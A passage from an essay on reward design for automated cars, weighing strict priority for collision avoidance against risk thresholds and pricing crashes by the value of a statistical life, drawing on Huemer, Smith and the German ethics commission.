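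A reward that counts only a car's own collisions does not penalize the car for blocking an ambulance. The German commission requires an automated car to reach a "safe condition" without human help in an emergency, and it calls for a common definition of that condition. The definition should exclude stopping in a lane outside a fire station. To account for the harm caused by delaying emergency vehicles, the designer would have to rank protecting people first instead of avoiding collisions, and the car would have to estimate how much harm a delay might do.

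### Absolute rules and small probabilities

Philosophers have met the same difficulty in moral theories with absolute rules, which forbid some kinds of act however much good they would do. Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, asked what such a rule requires of people who are unsure whether it forbids an act. In their example, a skier is about to cause the deaths of several people, possibly on purpose, and the only way to save them is to kill the skier. Someone who would kill a deliberate attacker but never an innocent person has to decide how much doubt about the skier's intent is acceptable.

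In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, Huemer (2010) applies the problem to every theory that gives one consideration strict priority over another. He considers three levels of risk at which the priority might take effect and rejects all of them. The middle column shows how each level would apply to a car.

| When the priority takes effect | What the car does | Huemer's objection |
|---|---|---|
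| At any risk above zero | Stays parked | The rule forbids almost everything |
| Only when the harm is certain | Trades crash risk against time | The rule almost never applies |
| Above a threshold | Drives when the risk is low enough | Two acceptable acts can add up to an unacceptable one |

Huemer illustrates the choice with criminal trials. A court that must never punish an innocent person has to require absolute certainty, so it can convict nobody. If it accepts anything less, it will eventually punish an innocent person.

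Most designers would choose a threshold, so the objection in the last row matters most for driving. Suppose a rule forbids any trip with more than a one-in-a-million risk of killing someone, whatever the benefit. The rule allows two worthwhile trips that each carry a risk of 0.6 in a million. Together they carry a risk of 1.2 in a million, so the rule would forbid them if someone described them as a single act. Huemer sets aside cases in which one act changes the effect of the other, as when cutting either of two wires defuses a bomb but cutting both sets it off. Neither trip changes the risk of the other, so it is hard to see why making both should be wrong if making each is right.

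### Can a threshold work?

One reply is to apply the threshold to everything the car does, not to each trip. Huemer answers that even a very cautious policy then becomes unacceptable if people follow it often enough. If each trip carries a one-in-a-billion risk, a thousandth of the threshold, a fleet reaches the threshold after about 1,000 trips.

It is also unclear whose trips should count. If other companies' trips count, a car may have to stay parked because a competitor's cars drove a lot yesterday. If only the car's own trips count, two identical cars at the same junction may have to behave differently because one has driven more that morning. Huemer finds the same oddity in trials, where a juror who had convicted someone on slightly doubtful evidence would need stronger evidence the next time.

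An engineer can accept a limit on crash risk more easily than a moral absolutist can. The engineer can treat one crash per 80,000 trips as a budget without believing that the next crash would be wrong in a way that the earlier ones were not. But whoever sets the budget has to weigh the benefits of driving against the risk of crashes, since otherwise the limit would be zero, and so collision avoidance no longer has absolute priority.

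Another version limits the risk to each individual. This has some appeal, because a pedestrian can reasonably object to bearing far more risk than others do. Huemer shows how it fails by imagining a soldier who can end a war either by shooting one man, who has a 10.1 per cent chance of being innocent, or by destroying one of ten cities at random. A limit of 10 per cent per person rules out the shooting but allows the destruction of a city, because each resident faces only a 10 per cent risk.

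The same thing can happen when a car chooses between routes. Suppose the limit on each person's risk of death is one in a million. One route passes a single road worker, who would face a risk of 1.1 in a million, and another passes 10,000 people, who would each face a risk of 0.9 in a million. The car has to take the second route, although it causes about 8,000 times as many deaths on average.

The German commission uses individual risk more cautiously. It argues that a manufacturer may be justified in programming cars to minimise the number of victims if this lowers the risk to every road user equally. It compares this to vaccination, which is in everyone's interest beforehand although it will harm a few people nobody can yet identify. This argument supports reducing total harm provided that everyone is equally protected, and it does not depend on a fixed limit on each person's risk.

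### Ignoring very small risks

Some philosophers have tried to repair strict priority by ignoring risks that are small enough. Lee-Stronach (2017), in *Moral priorities under risk*, argues that with the right tools from decision theory, such priorities can give satisfactory guidance under risk. Martin Smith, in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, develops the idea with an example about driving. Many people believe that no number of mild headaches could be as bad as a death, yet they would drive to a pharmacy to buy painkillers for a friend, even though the drive might kill someone. The two attitudes are consistent if people may ignore a risk that small.

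But the size of a risk depends on how one describes it. Smith imagines a pile of 10 million pills, ten of them poisoned, and a threshold of 1 in 5 million below which risks can be ignored. The risk of picking a poisoned pill is 1 in a million, which is too high to ignore. But the risk of picking any particular poisoned pill is only 1 in 10 million, so someone who considers the poisoned pills one at a time can ignore all ten.

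A driving agent that ignores risks below a threshold could make a mistake on a street with ten parked vans. If the risk that a child runs out from behind each van is just below the threshold, the agent ignores all ten risks and drives as if no child could appear. Lee-Stronach proposes comparing each outcome with the most likely one, so that the agent can never ignore every outcome. Smith replies that describing the outcomes in more detail can still change which risks the agent ignores.

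Smith's own solution distinguishes how improbable an outcome is from how abnormal it is, where abnormality means how much explanation the outcome would need. A fatal crash on a short drive with a sober driver and a well-maintained car would need a special explanation, such as a sudden loss of consciousness. Picking a poisoned pill from a pile known to contain some would not, and the same is true of each pill considered individually. If people may ignore only abnormal outcomes, they can no longer dismiss a risk by splitting it into smaller parts.

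This matches how people judge drivers. A child running out between parked vans near a school needs little explanation, so drivers are expected to be ready for it. A child on a motorway at night would need explaining, so they aren't expected to be ready for that. It is less convincing as a rule for a fleet, because cars that make millions of trips will regularly meet abnormal events, and a car that ignored brake failure would have no reason to leave extra room for it. Smith's theory allows people to ignore such risks but does not require them to. It can explain why the drive to the pharmacy is acceptable, but it gives little guidance on how carefully to drive there.

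### Priority for grave harm or for emergencies

If the priority covers only death and serious injury, the car no longer has to put avoiding a scraped bumper above all its other goals. But every trip carries some risk of death, so even a tiny change in that risk would still outweigh any lower-ranked goal. And if death ranks strictly above injury, the car would have to break ten people's legs for certain to avoid an added one-in-a-billion chance of killing someone.

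Another reply is to give collision avoidance priority only once the car is on the road. People decide whether a trip is worth its risk, and the car then chooses the safest manoeuvre available. The German commission's rules are similar. They base licensing on the overall balance of risks, and they put people before property when a dangerous situation has become unavoidable.

A car on the road can almost always wait or slow down. It can stay behind a van instead of overtaking, or drive at 10 km/h instead of 30. If it must always choose the safest option, it will crawl or stop, and allowing the trip will have achieved little.

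The reply is stronger if collision avoidance takes priority only in emergencies, when a serious collision is likely unless the car acts at once. Defining an emergency still requires a threshold, but its exact position matters less. The safest manoeuvre in an emergency rarely delays anyone much, so a well-chosen weighted sum would usually pick it too.

Huemer recommends giving up strict priority. If a harm that is sure to happen counts against an act with weight W, then a probability p of that harm should count with weight p × W. Serious wrongs can still have enormous weights, so that only extreme circumstances outweigh them. In a reward function, this amounts to a large but finite collision penalty, whose size the designer has to choose.

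### Pricing a crash

Knox and colleagues suggest answering this question by expressing every outcome in money. The reward for a drive would be the expected change in profit for everyone it affects, including people outside the car. Prices for non-financial outcomes would be based on what people would pay for them. All terms would then have the same unit and need no further weights.

The usual price put on a death is the value of a statistical life. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to lower their risk of death by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one death on average. The U.S. Department of Transportation currently uses this value, with 2025 as the base year, in its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which it updates for changes in prices and incomes.

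Suppose that overtaking the van at once saves one passenger 30 seconds, that the passenger's time is worth $20 an hour, and that a scraped bumper costs $3,000 to repair. The time saved is worth about 17 cents. Dividing that by the cost of a harm gives the highest added risk of that harm the car should accept if nothing else could go wrong.

| Harm | Price | Highest additional risk for 30 seconds |
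|---|---|---|
| Scraped bumper | $3,000 | 1 in 18,000 |
| Death | $14.2 million | 1 in 85 million |

These limits are far stricter than those implied by the rewards researchers have used to train agents. With discounting, CaRL's reward made a 35 per cent crash risk acceptable to save five seconds halfway along a one-kilometre route. At the prices above, saving five seconds would justify a risk of at most 1 in 108,000, even if the crash only scraped a bumper. In an emergency, pricing and strict priority nearly always lead to the same action, because a 10 per cent chance of killing someone counts as a loss of $1.42 million, and no delay or discomfort on a single trip comes close to that.

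They disagree about small risks spread over many trips. At these prices, saving 30 seconds on each of 85 million trips is worth one death. Anyone who thinks that no number of headaches could outweigh a life will probably reject this too. But each passenger accepts only a tiny risk for a small benefit, like the person who drives to the pharmacy, and it is hard to condemn the total while approving of every trip.

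The objection about consent is harder to answer. The total includes the cyclist's risk, but it doesn't reflect the fact that the passenger gets the benefit while the cyclist bears the danger. The German commission holds that people who create traffic risks must not sacrifice those who are not involved. A designer could respect this by giving more weight to risks imposed on people outside the car. That weight would be a moral judgement and could not be derived from what people are willing to pay.

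Official prices also change and attract criticism. The US transport department's figure for 2012 was $9.1 million. At that figure, and with the same price of time, the same 30 seconds would have justified more than one and a half times the risk of death. A notice in the Federal Register (2026) cites a proposal by the US Consumer Product Safety Commission to value children's lives at twice the adult figure, and an objection by W. Kip Viscusi of Vanderbilt University, who saw "no sound rationale" for the agency's approach. A car that used prices that vary by age in an unavoidable crash would break the German rule against distinguishing between victims by age. The value of a statistical life describes what people pay for small reductions in risk, so it is a poor guide to choosing which of two people to hit.

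Other goals are hard to value at all. Breaking the law can lead to fines, lost time or prison, and it also imposes costs on the police and courts. Even progress along a route is hard to value. Knox and colleagues note that a service that always drops passengers halfway covers the same average share of the route as one that cancels half its trips and completes the rest, but they would much prefer the second for their own commutes. The value of a partial trip also depends on its purpose, since someone collecting urgent medicine loses more by stopping short than someone buying a snack.

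Pricing collisions still involves moral choices, but it makes them easier to see. Whether saving 30 seconds is worth a risk of 1 in 85 million is easier to debate than whether a collision penalty should be 50 points. Pricing does not make training easier, because the resulting penalties can cause the agent to freeze.

### What crash records can show

Companies already operate robotaxis on public roads, but counting their crashes would not settle the question. A low injury rate is good evidence that a fleet is safe on the roads where it drives, but much weaker evidence of how collision avoidance ranks among the cars' goals.

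Knox and colleagues examined the measures then in use. California required companies to report how far their test cars drove per disengagement, which is when the automated system switches off or a safety driver takes over. It also required a report on every collision, from which people sometimes calculated the distance per collision. A cautious safety driver who takes over early lowers the distance per disengagement but raises the distance per collision, even though the software is the same. Both figures also depend on the difficulty of the roads and the version of the software.

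Counting only deaths avoids mixing them with scraped bumpers, but deaths are rare. If a fleet has driven 100 million miles without a fatal crash, its true fatal crash rate could still be as high as three per 100 million miles, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Injuries are more frequent, so their rate can be estimated sooner.

These measures cover only distance and one kind of bad event. A robotaxi that blocks a fire engine for ten minutes does not raise the collision count. It may have stopped because its designers ranked caution above everything else, or because it did not recognise the fire engine. A fleet with strict priority for collision avoidance and poor sensors could have the same crash rate as one with a modest collision penalty and excellent sensors.

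Outsiders would have to see what the cars do when their goals conflict to learn how those goals are ranked. The German commission recommended that a neutral body keep a central catalogue of traffic scenarios, which could serve as the basis for acceptance tests. A regulator could use such a catalogue to test each company's software on the same scenario, such as a stopped van blocking the road, and vary the risk of overtaking and the length of the wait to find out how much risk the software takes to save a minute. The commission also wanted public guidance on how to program and deploy automated cars, reviewed by an independent body.

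Companies could also publish their objectives. nuTonomy partly did so when Censi and colleagues described its approach, including which goals it ranked highest and lowest. But they illustrated it with simplified examples instead of the production rules, so readers cannot tell how the company's cars ranked most of the goals in between.
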